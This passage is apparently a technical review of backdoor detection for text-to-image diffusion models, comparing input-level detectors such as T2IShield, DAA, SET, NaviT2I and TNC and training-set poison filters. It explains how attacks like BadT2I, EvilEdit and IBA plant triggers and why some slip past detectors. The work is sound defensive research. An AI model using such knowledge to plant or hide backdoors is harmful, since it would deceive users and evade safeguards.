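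Guan and colleagues respond by adding a second term to the score, the negative of CLIP's similarity between the prompt and the image. An image of a bicycle should match a prompt about a motorbike less well than an image of a motorbike would. With 100 prompts for each version of BadT2I, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.94 for replaced objects, 0.90 for an inserted patch of pixels and 0.86 for a changed style. Guan and colleagues do not report its precision or recall. Li and colleagues are sceptical of using the added term alone, because they found that image–prompt similarity overlaps heavily between clean and triggered samples when an attack changes only part of the picture. They did not test the combined score.

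A clean prompt can also be mistaken for a poisoned one. A request for a particular country's flag leaves the model little room for variation, so its images may be as alike as those from a fixed-target backdoor. The only remedy Guan and colleagues offer is to append phrases to the prompt. A phrase such as "Iron Man" should change the image, but the size of the change depends on how much weight the model gives a few extra words relative to the original request. Guan and colleagues did not test clean prompts chosen because their images look alike.

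UFID's clean test prompts were captions from the datasets used to fine-tune the models, and it has done much worse on other prompts. Its AUROC averaged 0.63 over eight prompt attacks in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025), and Li and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 49%.

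## Detecting triggered prompts from signals inside the model

A test on the starting noise cannot detect a trigger in the prompt. The sampler draws the noise from N(0, I) regardless of the prompt, so the noise has the same distribution for triggered and clean prompts. At any threshold, DisDet or TERD would flag the same share of both, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Reading a prompt isn't enough to tell whether it contains a trigger. Some published triggers stand out on inspection, such as an invisible zero-width space or a foreign letter in an English word, but others are ordinary phrases like "beautiful cat". In the IBA attack, the trigger is the sentence's grammatical structure, so it can't be identified from any single word. The detectors in this section therefore run the suspect model for at least part of a generation and record how the prompt affects its computations.

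### Attention maps and noise predictions

The text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at each end. It turns every token into a vector, and the vector for the end marker carries a summary of the whole prompt. In a cross-attention layer, each location in the unfinished image draws on these vectors in different proportions:

M = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d), output = M·V.

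Q holds one vector per image location, K and V each hold one per token, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The softmax turns the scores at each location into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights for one token, laid out as a grid, are its *cross-attention map*. When a clean model generates an image of a man near a beach, the map for "beach" has high values where the beach will appear.

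At each step, the network outputs a *noise prediction*, its estimate of the noise in the current latent. A 50-step generation produces 50 of them. A service could share these predictions without revealing the model's weights, which is called *grey-box* access. Reading attention maps normally requires white-box access.

### Similarity between the maps of different words

*T2IShield* (2024) relies on what its developers call the assimilation phenomenon. The words of a clean prompt have different maps, but a strong trigger imposes its own pattern on the others, so the maps come to look alike. There are two versions of the test:

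- FTT measures how far the maps have contracted towards a common structure. It uses the Frobenius norm, ‖A‖_F = √(Σ a_ij²), which is the overall size of a matrix, and compares the result with a fixed threshold.
- CDA computes covariance matrices, which record how the maps vary together, and passes them to a linear discriminant. This is a classifier that someone must first train on labelled clean and triggered prompts.

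Both versions take their maps from a complete image generation. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed them at about 3.2 seconds per prompt on an RTX 4090 graphics card, nearly all of it spent generating the image. The test took 0.09 milliseconds for FTT and 12.59 milliseconds for CDA, so it adds almost no time when the service needs the image anyway.

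Assimilation is easiest to see when the trigger determines the whole image. If the trigger only changes a dog into a zebra, the other words still control where the grass and sky appear, so their maps can stay distinct.

### Change in attention over the generation steps

Wang and colleagues, who had also developed T2IShield, next studied how fast the attention maps change rather than the maps themselves. Their method, Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), focuses on the end marker, which summarizes the prompt. In a clean generation, they suggest, attention moves quickly from the end marker to the important words. The shift is slower with a triggered prompt because the trigger holds the model to a learned pattern.

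The simpler version, DAA-I, measures the change in token i's map between two steps:

ΔI_i(t) = ‖M_i(t+1) − M_i(t)‖_F.

It then subtracts the average change of the other tokens from the change of the end marker, and adds up the result over three early steps:

DAA-I = Σ [ΔI_end(j) − mean of ΔI_i(j) over the other tokens], for j = 3, 4, 5.

Suppose the end marker's map changes by 0.010 at each step and the others change by 0.008 on average. The score is 3 × (0.010 − 0.008) = 0.006. If the end marker's map changed by only 0.007, the score would be 3 × (0.007 − 0.008) = −0.003. DAA flags prompts with low scores, and the threshold for DAA-I is 0.00048, so it would accept the first prompt and flag the second.

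DAA-S, the second version, also accounts for similarity between maps. It gives each token a state and lets the states evolve by

dX/dt = F·X + c·A_t·X,

where X lists the states. The matrix A_t pulls together the states of tokens with similar maps, and F pulls every state towards zero, ten times as strongly for the end marker as for the rest. DAA-S then applies the same subtraction to the changes in these states. Wang and colleagues prove that the system always settles down, but the proof covers clean and triggered prompts alike and so does not explain why their scores should differ. The evidence for using the end marker is experimental. When they substituted the start marker or averaged over all tokens, the average AUROC fell from 0.86 or higher to between 0.64 and 0.68.

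DAA needs white-box access and, unlike most detectors in this report, labelled triggered prompts. For each of five attacks, Wang and colleagues trained six backdoored models with different triggers. They used prompts from four of the models to choose the steps and the threshold, and kept the other two models for testing. DAA was therefore tested on new triggers, but only for attacks already used to tune it.

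They also discarded prompts whose trigger had failed, keeping a triggered prompt only if two image–text models, CLIP and BLIP, both scored its image as closer to the attacker's target than to the prompt. A TPR measured on such data is the share of *working* triggers that the detector catches, so multiplying the ASR by one minus the TPR gives the remaining attack success without the independence assumption.

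DAA is fast because it stops early. DAA-I needs 5 denoising steps and DAA-S needs 6, which took 0.32 and 0.41 seconds per prompt. UFID, with 15 generations, took 47 seconds in the same test. A service that uses DAA can refuse a prompt before producing an image.

### Response to rescaled attention

Instead of observing a normal generation, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the attention and measure the reaction. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores S = Q·Kᵀ/√d by a factor λ before the softmax and compares the new output with the original:

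R^λ = softmax(λS)·V, D(λ) = MSE(R^λ, R¹),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A factor below 1 evens out the competition between tokens, and a factor above 1 lets the strongest token take nearly everything.

An example with two tokens at one location shows why the response to scaling is informative. If the tokens have values of 1 and 0 and scores of 2 and 1, the first token has a weight of 0.73. Multiplying the scores by 0.2 lowers that weight to 0.55 and gives a D of 0.033, while multiplying them by 10 raises it to almost 1 and gives a D of 0.072. If the scores are instead 4 and 0, the first token's weight starts at 0.98, and the same scalings give D values of 0.085 and 0.0003. A trigger that changes the tokens' relative scores should therefore change the pattern of responses, even if the unscaled map looks normal.

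SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 at the first five denoising steps and in selected layers. It collects all the values of D into one vector, and a small network compresses the vector to a point z. The defender trains that network on 1,000 clean prompts so that their points lie close to a centre c. Training also sets a radius R by minimising

R² + (1/νN) · Σ max(0, ‖z_i − c‖² − R²),

where N is the number of clean prompts and ν controls the share of them that may fall outside the radius. The detection score of a new prompt is ‖z − c‖², and SET flags the prompt if this exceeds R². The defender needs white-box access but no triggered examples. If each factor requires its own pass, the probe takes 30 denoising steps, more than half of a 50-step generation.

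Li, Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Near λ = 1, the average of D over a class of prompts behaves like Γ(λ − 1)², so if Γ differs between clean and triggered prompts, the two averages differ too. The theorem assumes that Γ differs and does not prove it. It also concerns only averages, which can differ even when individual prompts overlap heavily. It applies to factors close to 1, whereas SET uses factors as far from 1 as 0.2 and 20. Under the theorem, triggered prompts may respond more or less than clean ones, depending on the attack. SET can allow for both cases because it measures distance from the clean centre in any direction.

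The settings matter more than they should. The default version has an average AUROC of 0.951. Li, Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time, and every change brought a large drop:

- With 800 or 1,200 clean reference prompts instead of 1,000, AUROC fell to 0.618 or 0.445.
- With three or seven denoising steps instead of five, it fell to 0.420 or 0.683.
- Without an additional rescaling of self-attention, the layers that relate image locations to each other, it fell to 0.338.

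Li, Li and colleagues explain that extra clean prompts can enlarge the clean region. That might account for a gradual decline, but AUROC recovered to 0.701 with 1,500 prompts, so the results may depend heavily on chance during training. A defender who has only clean prompts could not tell which of these versions worked. If Li, Li and colleagues chose the defaults based on performance on the tested attacks, 0.951 is also an optimistic estimate for a new attack.

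### Neuron activations when a word is masked

NaviT2I, from *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, looks for a single word with too much influence. It masks the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how much the network's internal values (activations) change at the start of generation. It adjusts each change for how much the masking alters the prompt's meaning, because removing "dog" should matter more than removing "the". The detection score depends on how far the most abnormal token stands out from the rest, and the defender sets the threshold by fitting a distribution to the scores of clean prompts.

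This method also requires white-box access. Computation grows with the length of the prompt, since each token needs its own masked run, but each run lasts only one step. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports a total of about 7 denoising steps, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID with four images. The method is likely to miss triggers spread over a whole sentence, where no single token stands out, and backdoors that take effect after the first step.

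### Disagreement between adjacent noise predictions

*Backdoor Sentinel* avoids choosing a step in advance. Its detector compares each noise prediction with the next and calls the difference Temporal Noise Consistency (TNC):

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1}).

Clean generations change smoothly from one prediction to the next, whereas a trigger tends to produce a spike at the steps where it diverts the image towards the target. The detector needs only the noise log and a reference set of 500 clean prompts, from which it computes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at every step. The threshold for step t is

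τ_t = μ_t + k_t·σ_t, with k_t = 2.5 + 3.5 · (σ_max − σ_t)/(σ_max − σ_min).

The multiplier is 2.5 at the step where clean prompts vary most and 6 where they vary least. The detector flags a prompt if TNC exceeds the threshold at any step in the first 60% of generation. Leaving out the remaining steps seems reasonable for BadT2I, an attack that fine-tunes the model on poisoned image–text pairs, because its attack success rate was zero when the researchers confined the backdoor to those steps.

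Testing many steps makes the false-positive rate hard to predict from the formula alone. For a Gaussian value, a multiplier of 2.5 gives a false alarm 0.6% of the time. Over 30 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 17%. The actual rate should be lower, because most steps have a larger multiplier and adjacent steps are correlated. A defender could control the rate by computing, for each clean prompt, the largest value of (TNC_t − μ_t)/(k_t·σ_t) over the monitored steps, and setting one threshold on that maximum.

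Detection adds little computation because the model computes the noise predictions anyway. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports an average of 8.3 steps to detection, which probably covers only flagged prompts, since a clean prompt has to pass all the monitored steps.

The reference set must match the way the service generates images. Most text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance, which computes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it, then multiplies the difference by a chosen factor. A larger factor changes the size of the predictions. When *Backdoor Sentinel* kept a reference set made with a factor of 7.5 but generated images with other factors, detection deteriorated sharply, even though the backdoor still worked every time. Using separate reference statistics for each factor restored detection performance. A service that lets users choose the factor would therefore need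 several reference sets.

### Learning how clean generations evolve

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, combine all three kinds of signal. Their detector, NDDL, summarises each step by a short vector r_t. It includes the concentration of the attention maps, the size and frequency content of the latent, and similar properties of the noise prediction. A small network learns from clean prompts to predict r_{t+1} from r_t and t. For a new prompt, NDDL computes the prediction error

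E_t = ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖² / d,

where r̂_{t+1} is the prediction and d is now the length of the vector. It averages E_t over short windows of steps and takes the largest average as the detection score. The threshold is the mean score of separate clean prompts plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The method needs white-box access.

Suppose the predictor's error is at most η on a clean transition. If the trigger shifts a transition by δ, the error on it is at least ‖δ‖ − η, so clean and triggered errors cannot overlap when ‖δ‖ > 2η. This bound assumes that, apart from the shift, the predictor is equally accurate along a triggered generation, although it was not trained on any.

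In tests against BadT2I, no single signal was enough to detect triggered prompts reliably. AUROC was 0.62 with attention only, 0.60 with the latent only and 0.63 with the noise only. Attention and the latent together reached 0.89, and all three reached 0.99. The noise summary performed much worse than TNC did against the same attack in *Backdoor Sentinel*, perhaps because the summary reduces the whole array to a few numbers before comparing steps.

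NDDL worked best on steps 16 to 30 of 50 and worst on the first 15. DAA, SET and NaviT2I all use the first few steps, so the best steps to examine seem to depend on the quantity measured as well as on the attack.

### Results by attack

The four papers share several attacks, including RickRolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I. Two others are EvilEdit, which edits the cross-attention weights so that a phrase such as "beautiful dog" produces an image of a zebra, and IBA, which alters the text encoder and was designed to leave few traces in attention.

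The table's second column identifies each paper by the detector it introduced: DAA for Wang and colleagues, SET for Li, Li and colleagues, TNC for *Backdoor Sentinel* and NDDL for Li, Liu and colleagues. An asterisk means the detector's own developers ran the test. Where BadT2I has two figures, the first is for a one-token trigger and the second for a whole sentence. All figures are AUROC, and each average covers the attacks in its row.

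| Detector | Paper | RickRolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA | Other attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | DAA* | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.94 | – | 0.80 |
| T2IShield, FTT | SET | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.41 | – | 0.65 |
| T2IShield, FTT | TNC | – | 0.78 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.54 | – | Personalization 0.56 | 0.55 |
| T2IShield, CDA | DAA* | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.81 | – | 0.78 |
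| T2IShield, CDA | SET | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.06 | – | 0.69 |
| T2IShield, CDA | TNC | – | 0.86 | 0.51, 0.58 | 0.50 | – | Personalization 0.69 | 0.63 |
| T2IShield | NDDL | 0.86 | – | 0.85 | 0.86 | – | MasqLoRA 0.82, STEBA 0.74 | 0.82 |
| UFID | DAA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.66 | – | 0.77 |
| UFID | SET | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.14 | – | 0.46 |
| UFID | TNC | – | 0.98 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.50 | – | Personalization 0.71 | 0.65 |
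| UFID | NDDL | 0.62 | – | 0.71 | 0.62 | – | MasqLoRA 0.68, STEBA 0.52 | 0.63 |
| DAA-S | DAA* | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.98 | – | 0.88 |
| DAA-S | SET | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.78 | – | 0.86 |
| NaviT2I | SET | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 | – | 0.85 |
| NaviT2I | TNC | – | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.86 | 0.75 | – | Personalization 0.66 | 0.84 |
| NaviT2I | NDDL | 0.89 | – | 0.97 | 0.96 | – | MasqLoRA 0.92, STEBA 0.80 | 0.91 |
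| SET | SET* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 | – | 0.95 |
| TNC | TNC* | – | 1.00 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.80 | – | Personalization 0.81 | 0.91 |
| STEDF | NDDL | 0.97 | – | 0.99 | 0.98 | – | MasqLoRA 0.98, STEBA 0.90 | 0.96 |
| NDDL | NDDL* | 0.98 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | MasqLoRA 0.98, STEBA 0.97 | 0.98 |

MasqLoRA hides its backdoor in a small add-on file of weights. STEBA is a recent attack designed to plant backdoors more efficiently, and the same paper presents a detector called STEDF.

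Each paper's own detector has the highest average in that paper's tests, and in these comparisons only the original teams have tested SET, TNC and NDDL. Detectors with similar averages can also have different weaknesses. In the SET paper's tests, NaviT2I averages 0.85 and DAA-S 0.86, but on the two hardest attacks, EvilEdit and IBA, NaviT2I averages 0.63 and DAA-S 0.77. NaviT2I makes up the difference with nearly perfect scores on attacks that several other methods also detect.

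VillanDiffusion is the easiest attack for most detectors to catch. It always produces the same image when triggered, which removes the normal variation that UFID looks for and distorts both attention and noise. EvilEdit is much harder to catch because it changes one object, and the prompt still determines the rest of the scene. *Backdoor Sentinel* gives the same reason for the low scores on BadT2I, whose patch covers only part of the image. It attributes NaviT2I's 0.66 on the Personalization attack to that attack disturbing the noise mainly in the middle or later steps. Li, Li and colleagues attribute the low scores on IBA to its sentence-level trigger, which contains no abnormal word for a detector to find.

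### Why the re-tests disagree

The same detector often gets very different scores against the same named attack. CDA's AUROC for BadT2I is 0.50 in one paper and 0.998 in another, and UFID's AUROC for RickRolling ranges from 0.37 to 0.98. Each test uses hundreds of prompts, so sampling error can't explain gaps this large.

One cause is that different papers use the same attack with different targets. Wang and colleagues used RickRolling to replace the whole prompt with a scene such as "a white teapot", which makes the outputs very repetitive and therefore easier for UFID to detect. Guan and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.87 for UFID when RickRolling changed just the style. Wang and colleagues used BadT2I to replace objects, while *Backdoor Sentinel* used it to insert a patch.

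The choice of clean prompts also matters. Wang and colleagues made theirs by removing the trigger from the triggered prompts, so the two groups describe the same scenes. For EvilEdit, *Backdoor Sentinel* compared 500 prompts containing "beautiful dog" or "beautiful dogs" with 500 that didn't mention dogs. Li, Li and colleagues took a similar approach with cats. A detector that only recognised the animal could score well on such a test but would be useless in practice, because it would flag every innocent request for that animal.

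There is some evidence that TNC partly responds to the subject of the prompt. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports an ASR of 46.8% for its EvilEdit model, so more than half of the triggered prompts did not produce a zebra. If the failed triggers left the noise looking like that of clean prompts, even a perfect detector of the successful ones would have an AUROC of only 0.468 + 0.532/2 = 0.73. TNC scored 0.80, so either failed triggers still disturb the noise or the detector is partly responding to the subject. Running it on clean prompts about dogs would show which explanation is right.

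Some AUROCs are far below 0.5, which means the detector ranks triggered prompts as *cleaner* than clean ones. Reversing the sign of CDA's score would change its AUROC on IBA from 0.055 to 0.945. The attention maps in that test evidently differed between triggered and clean prompts, but in the opposite direction from the one CDA had learned. A defender without examples of the attack would not know to reverse the score.

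Re-testing can also raise a detector's score. DAA-S had an AUROC of 0.61 on BadT2I in its developers' own test and 0.97 in the SET paper, although it scored lower there on VillanDiffusion and IBA. The backdoored models in the two tests must differ in ways that affect the detector, so an AUROC for "BadT2I" applies only to the few models tested.

In the main results from Li, Liu and colleagues, AUROC is almost identical to accuracy for every detector, for example 71.4% and 71.5% for UFID against BadT2I. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts formed two overlapping bell curves, an accuracy of 71.5% would normally come with an AUROC of about 79%. The two measures coincide when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, because the ROC curve then has a single point between its corners and the area under it equals the balanced accuracy. The match isn't exact, so this may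 not be what happened, but if it is, the AUROC column adds no information to the accuracy column.

### Newer models

Most of these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. On SDXL, a larger model, TNC's average AUROC over four attack settings was 0.83 and NaviT2I's was 0.76. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer instead of the earlier denoising network and predicts a direction of movement rather than noise, so *Backdoor Sentinel* compared successive latents. It obtained AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92 for the two BadT2I triggers, while NaviT2I scored 0.505, no better than guessing.

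Li, Liu and colleagues tested RickRolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where NDDL's AUROC was 0.93 and NaviT2I's was 0.83. So NaviT2I does not fail on every model of this kind, but every detector tested on both generations did worse on the newer one in at least some tests.

### Thresholds and low false-positive rates

None of the four papers gives a TPR at a fixed low FPR among its main results. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, SET's average AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to a TPR of about 51% at 1% FPR, and its 0.83 on EvilEdit to about 17%. Real scores may be distributed differently, so these figures are only rough guides.

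The clean test sets were large enough to support a claim at 1% FPR but not at 0.1%. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* and *Backdoor Sentinel* each used 500 clean prompts per attack, so a 1% FPR means five false alarms. Li, Liu and colleagues used 1,000, so it means ten, and the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Wang and colleagues had 6,500 clean prompts in total, but these covered five attacks and included the training data. If every trigger contributed equally, about 430 per attack remained for testing.

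Against VillanDiffusion, TNC had an AUROC of 1.000 but an accuracy of 96.2%, or 38 errors in 1,000 prompts. If both figures come from the same scores, the ranking was so close to perfect that at least 35 of the errors at the threshold used must be of one kind. TNC therefore either flagged at least 7% of the clean prompts or missed at least 7% of the triggered ones. False alarms seem more likely because the attack is so conspicuous, and a 7% rate would produce 70,000 of them per million clean prompts.

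Accuracy on a balanced test set also gives the gap between TPR and FPR, since TPR − FPR = 2 × accuracy − 1. On IBA, SET's AUROC was 0.93 but its accuracy was 64.9%, so its TPR was about 30 percentage points above its FPR. SET ranked the prompts well, but the radius it had learned from clean prompts was a poor threshold for this attack.

The most extreme case is T2IShield's FTT, which had an AUROC of 0.94 on IBA but an F1 score of 0.71% in tests by Wang and colleagues. With an F1 that low, FTT must have caught fewer than one in a hundred triggered prompts at its fixed threshold of 2.5, unless nearly all of its alarms were false. Even DAA-S, whose threshold came from labelled attacks, had an F1 of only 66.7% on IBA, despite an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that flags every prompt would also get 66.7% on a balanced test set.

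Better calibration would take little computing. Wang and colleagues set UFID's threshold using 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection. At the speeds they measured, scoring that many prompts would take DAA-S about 20 minutes, T2IShield under three hours and UFID about 39 hours. A sample of 3,000 is enough to set a threshold at an FPR of 0.1%, though the threshold would depend on only three false alarms.

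## Finding poisoned images in the training set

A defender who has the training set can compare its images with one another, which isn't possible with a single query. A hundred images that share an odd feature may stand out as a group even if each one looks acceptable. The defender also has more time, because the check runs once, before anyone uses the model. But the defender may have no clean reference set, since the poisoned images could be anywhere in the only data available.

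The best-known methods come from work on image classifiers. There is little evidence on diffusion models, and much of the recent progress concerns models that match images with text or describe images.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

To poison a classifier, an attacker might put a small mark on pictures of planes and label them as birds, so that the classifier learns to associate the mark with "bird". Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that such images leave a trace in the network's internal representation. Their method works as follows:

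1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Embed the images. For each image x_i with a given label, record the values in a late layer as a vector R(x_i).
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average, R̄.
4. Find the leading direction v, along which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Rank the images by their squared projection onto that direction, τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄)·v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring images from every label, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train a new classifier on the rest.

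The mark alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies it in the representation and moves the marked images away from the genuine bird images. When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In most runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after filtering. The worst run in the main results left 57 of 250, but the retrained classifier assigned only 2.0% of marked test images to the attacker's label, compared with 1.2% for a classifier trained on clean data. That run also had the weakest backdoor before filtering, with a success rate of 74.2%. The method seems to work best when the backdoor is strong, because a strong backdoor changes the representation most.

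With 250 poisoned images, the last step removes 375 images from each of ten labels. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean, so the FPR is at least 7%.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) also trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the activations in its last hidden layer. It then reduces their dimensions and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split each label's images into two groups. The classifier should recognise a real bird by its features and a marked plane by its mark, so the two should fall into different groups. But k-means produces two groups even when the data are clean, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender needs another rule to decide whether the split indicates poisoning.

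Neither method can find poisoned images whose representations overlap with those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training images. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the method was given the poisoned class, which made the task easier. It flagged 135 images for each pair of classes, but in most pairs none of the flagged images was poisoned.

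### What is lost without class labels

Both methods examine one label at a time, whereas images from the web usually come with free-form captions. A lemma from Tran and colleagues helps to show what the labels contribute. Let ε be the poisoned share of a group of images, and let σ² be the largest variance of the clean or poisoned vectors in any direction. The leading direction is guaranteed to separate the two if the distance between their averages satisfies

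‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

With 250 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, ε is 4.8% and the required distance is about 11σ. If the defender pools all ten labels, ε falls to 0.5% and the distance rises to about 35σ. σ also increases, because the group now contains frogs and lorries as well as birds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work at shorter distances. It worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" label, but a web dataset is far more varied.

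Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, avoid the need for labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. They worked with CLIP and found that poisoned images have much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones in its representation. One of their scores is the simplified local outlier factor:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σ dist_k(q)/dist_k(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of image q,

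where dist_k is the distance from an image to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for a suspect image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2. A clean image in an evenly populated region would score about 1. Huang and colleagues say that detectors of this kind can clean CC3M, a dataset of about three million pairs, within 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. They did not test diffusion models.

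### Searching the images a poisoned model generates

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, studied what happens when an attacker contaminates only the data and the victim trains a diffusion model normally. They chose a target class, marked some images from the other classes with either a small black-and-white square or a faint Hello Kitty picture, and gave those images the target's label or caption, such as "A photo of a garbage truck". They trained a DDPM on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two small sets of photographs, ImageNette and Caltech15. The ordinary target caption causes the bad behaviour, so the user doesn't need to add a special trigger.

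The models generated the mark more often than it appeared in the training data. With 10% of the non-target images in ImageNette poisoned, 73.4% of images generated from the garbage-truck caption contained the square. About 47% of the training images with that caption contained the square, assuming the ten classes are equal in size. Pan and colleagues call this *trigger amplification* and tested whether it makes poisoning easier to detect in generated images than in the training set.

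The three detectors tested here were designed for classifiers. Cognitive Distillation (CD) looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the classifier's output, which should be very small if a mark determines that output. STRIP blends the image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same. FCT measures how much the image's features change when it is transformed. The table shows AUROC with 1% of the images poisoned, first on the training set and then on generated images.

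| Dataset | Detector | Square: training → generated | Hello Kitty: training → generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | CD | 0.966 → 0.972 | 0.553 → 0.581 |
| ImageNette | STRIP | 0.828 → 0.862 | 0.819 → 0.834 |
| ImageNette | FCT | 0.928 → 0.954 | 0.675 → 0.712 |
| Caltech15 | CD | 0.880 → 0.973 | 0.551 → 0.803 |
| Caltech15 | STRIP | 0.758 → 0.828 | 0.706 → 0.774 |
| Caltech15 | FCT | 0.799 → 0.847 | 0.759 → 0.806 |
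| CIFAR-10 | CD | 0.969 → 0.972 | 0.801 → 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | STRIP | 0.922 → 0.924 | 0.922 → 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | FCT | 0.877 → 0.911 | 0.851 → 0.898 |

Including the tests at 5% and 10%, AUROC was higher on generated images in all 54 comparisons, by an average of 0.06. Pan and colleagues don't report the TPR at a low FPR. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, CD's AUROC of 0.966 on the ImageNette training set would correspond to a TPR of about 60% at 1% FPR, and its AUROC of 0.553 to a TPR of less than 2%.

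The improvement is less useful than it looks, because a detector that flags a generated image does not identify the training images responsible. It can warn the defender that the dataset is poisoned, but only after someone has trained a diffusion model on it, which took Pan and colleagues about 24 hours on four GPUs. The detectors also need a classifier trained on the poisoned data with class labels. The paper's Stable Diffusion experiments all use the target caption as the prompt, but a real defender wouldn't know the target and would have to generate images for every class.

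### Filtering by caption, training loss and influence

A simpler filter removes images that don't match their captions. It works well against crude mislabelling, and in *Nightshade* (2023) it caught 89% of mislabelled pairs at 10% FPR. The Nightshade tool makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong meaning for a word such as "dog". The altered pictures still appear to match their captions, and the same filter caught only 47% of them.

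Filtering out images with unusually high training loss also caught only 47% of poisoned images at a 10% FPR, because many ordinary web images have a high loss too. Searching for outliers among the training gradients caught less than 32%. *Nightshade* reports 73% precision for the loss filter, but a 47% TPR and 10% FPR would give that precision only if more than a third of the tested images were poisoned. If 300 of 500,000 images were poisoned, precision would be about 0.3%.

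A later detector, LightShed, looks for the alteration itself. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it uses an autoencoder to reconstruct the suspected change to an image, and flags the image if the reconstruction's entropy is high enough. It then subtracts the change so the defender can keep the image. LightShed accurately reconstructs changes made by several known tools, including ones like Nightshade, but this is weak evidence that it would work on unfamiliar kinds of poison.

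Some poisoned images don't look suspicious on their own. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) inserts a logo into many training images so that the model adds it to pictures without any trigger in the prompt. Its developers expect filters that check one image at a time to struggle to detect these images. GPT-4o could find the repeated logo when they showed it several images together, but they left an efficient version of this check for future work. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports a similar problem with preference data, the pairs of images that teach a model which picture people prefer. The images in the poisoned pairs match their prompts, so a filter that compares images with prompts keeps them.

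*CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defends against an attack that hides features of a copyrighted picture in training images that don't infringe copyright themselves. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each training image pushed the model towards an infringing output, concentrating on the relevant part of the picture. With 10% of the data poisoned, it found 59.6% of the poisoned images in a Pokemon dataset with a precision of 76.8%, and 56.7% in a more varied dataset with a precision of 88.3%. These figures imply FPRs of about 2.0% and 0.8%. They may be optimistic, because Guo and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 in the same tests. The method needs an infringing output to trace, so it is more useful for investigating a known attack than for screening new data.

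*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these filters, compares each image's neighbours with its caption's neighbours, looks for repeated phrases, and checks whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit the image better. It removes examples that rank highly on several of these measures. Over 19 attack settings, its average TPR was 98.4% at an FPR of 5.4%. Filtering by CLIPScore caught only 36.5% of poisoned images on average. CLIPScore caught 97.4% in a simple patch attack but none in two attacks with more plausible image-caption pairs. None of the 19 settings involved an image diffusion model.

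### The cost of filtering and the poison that remains

Suppose a dataset contains one million images, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are poisoned. A filter with an FPR of 1% discards 9,990 clean images and at most 1,000 poisoned ones, so at least 90% of the discarded images are clean. At TraceGuard's average FPR, the filter would discard about 54,000 clean images.

Losing 1% of the clean images at random would probably do little harm, but filters tend to remove unusual ones. *Nightshade* warns that discarding harmless outliers could make a model worse at rare subjects. Even on datasets without any poison, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several.

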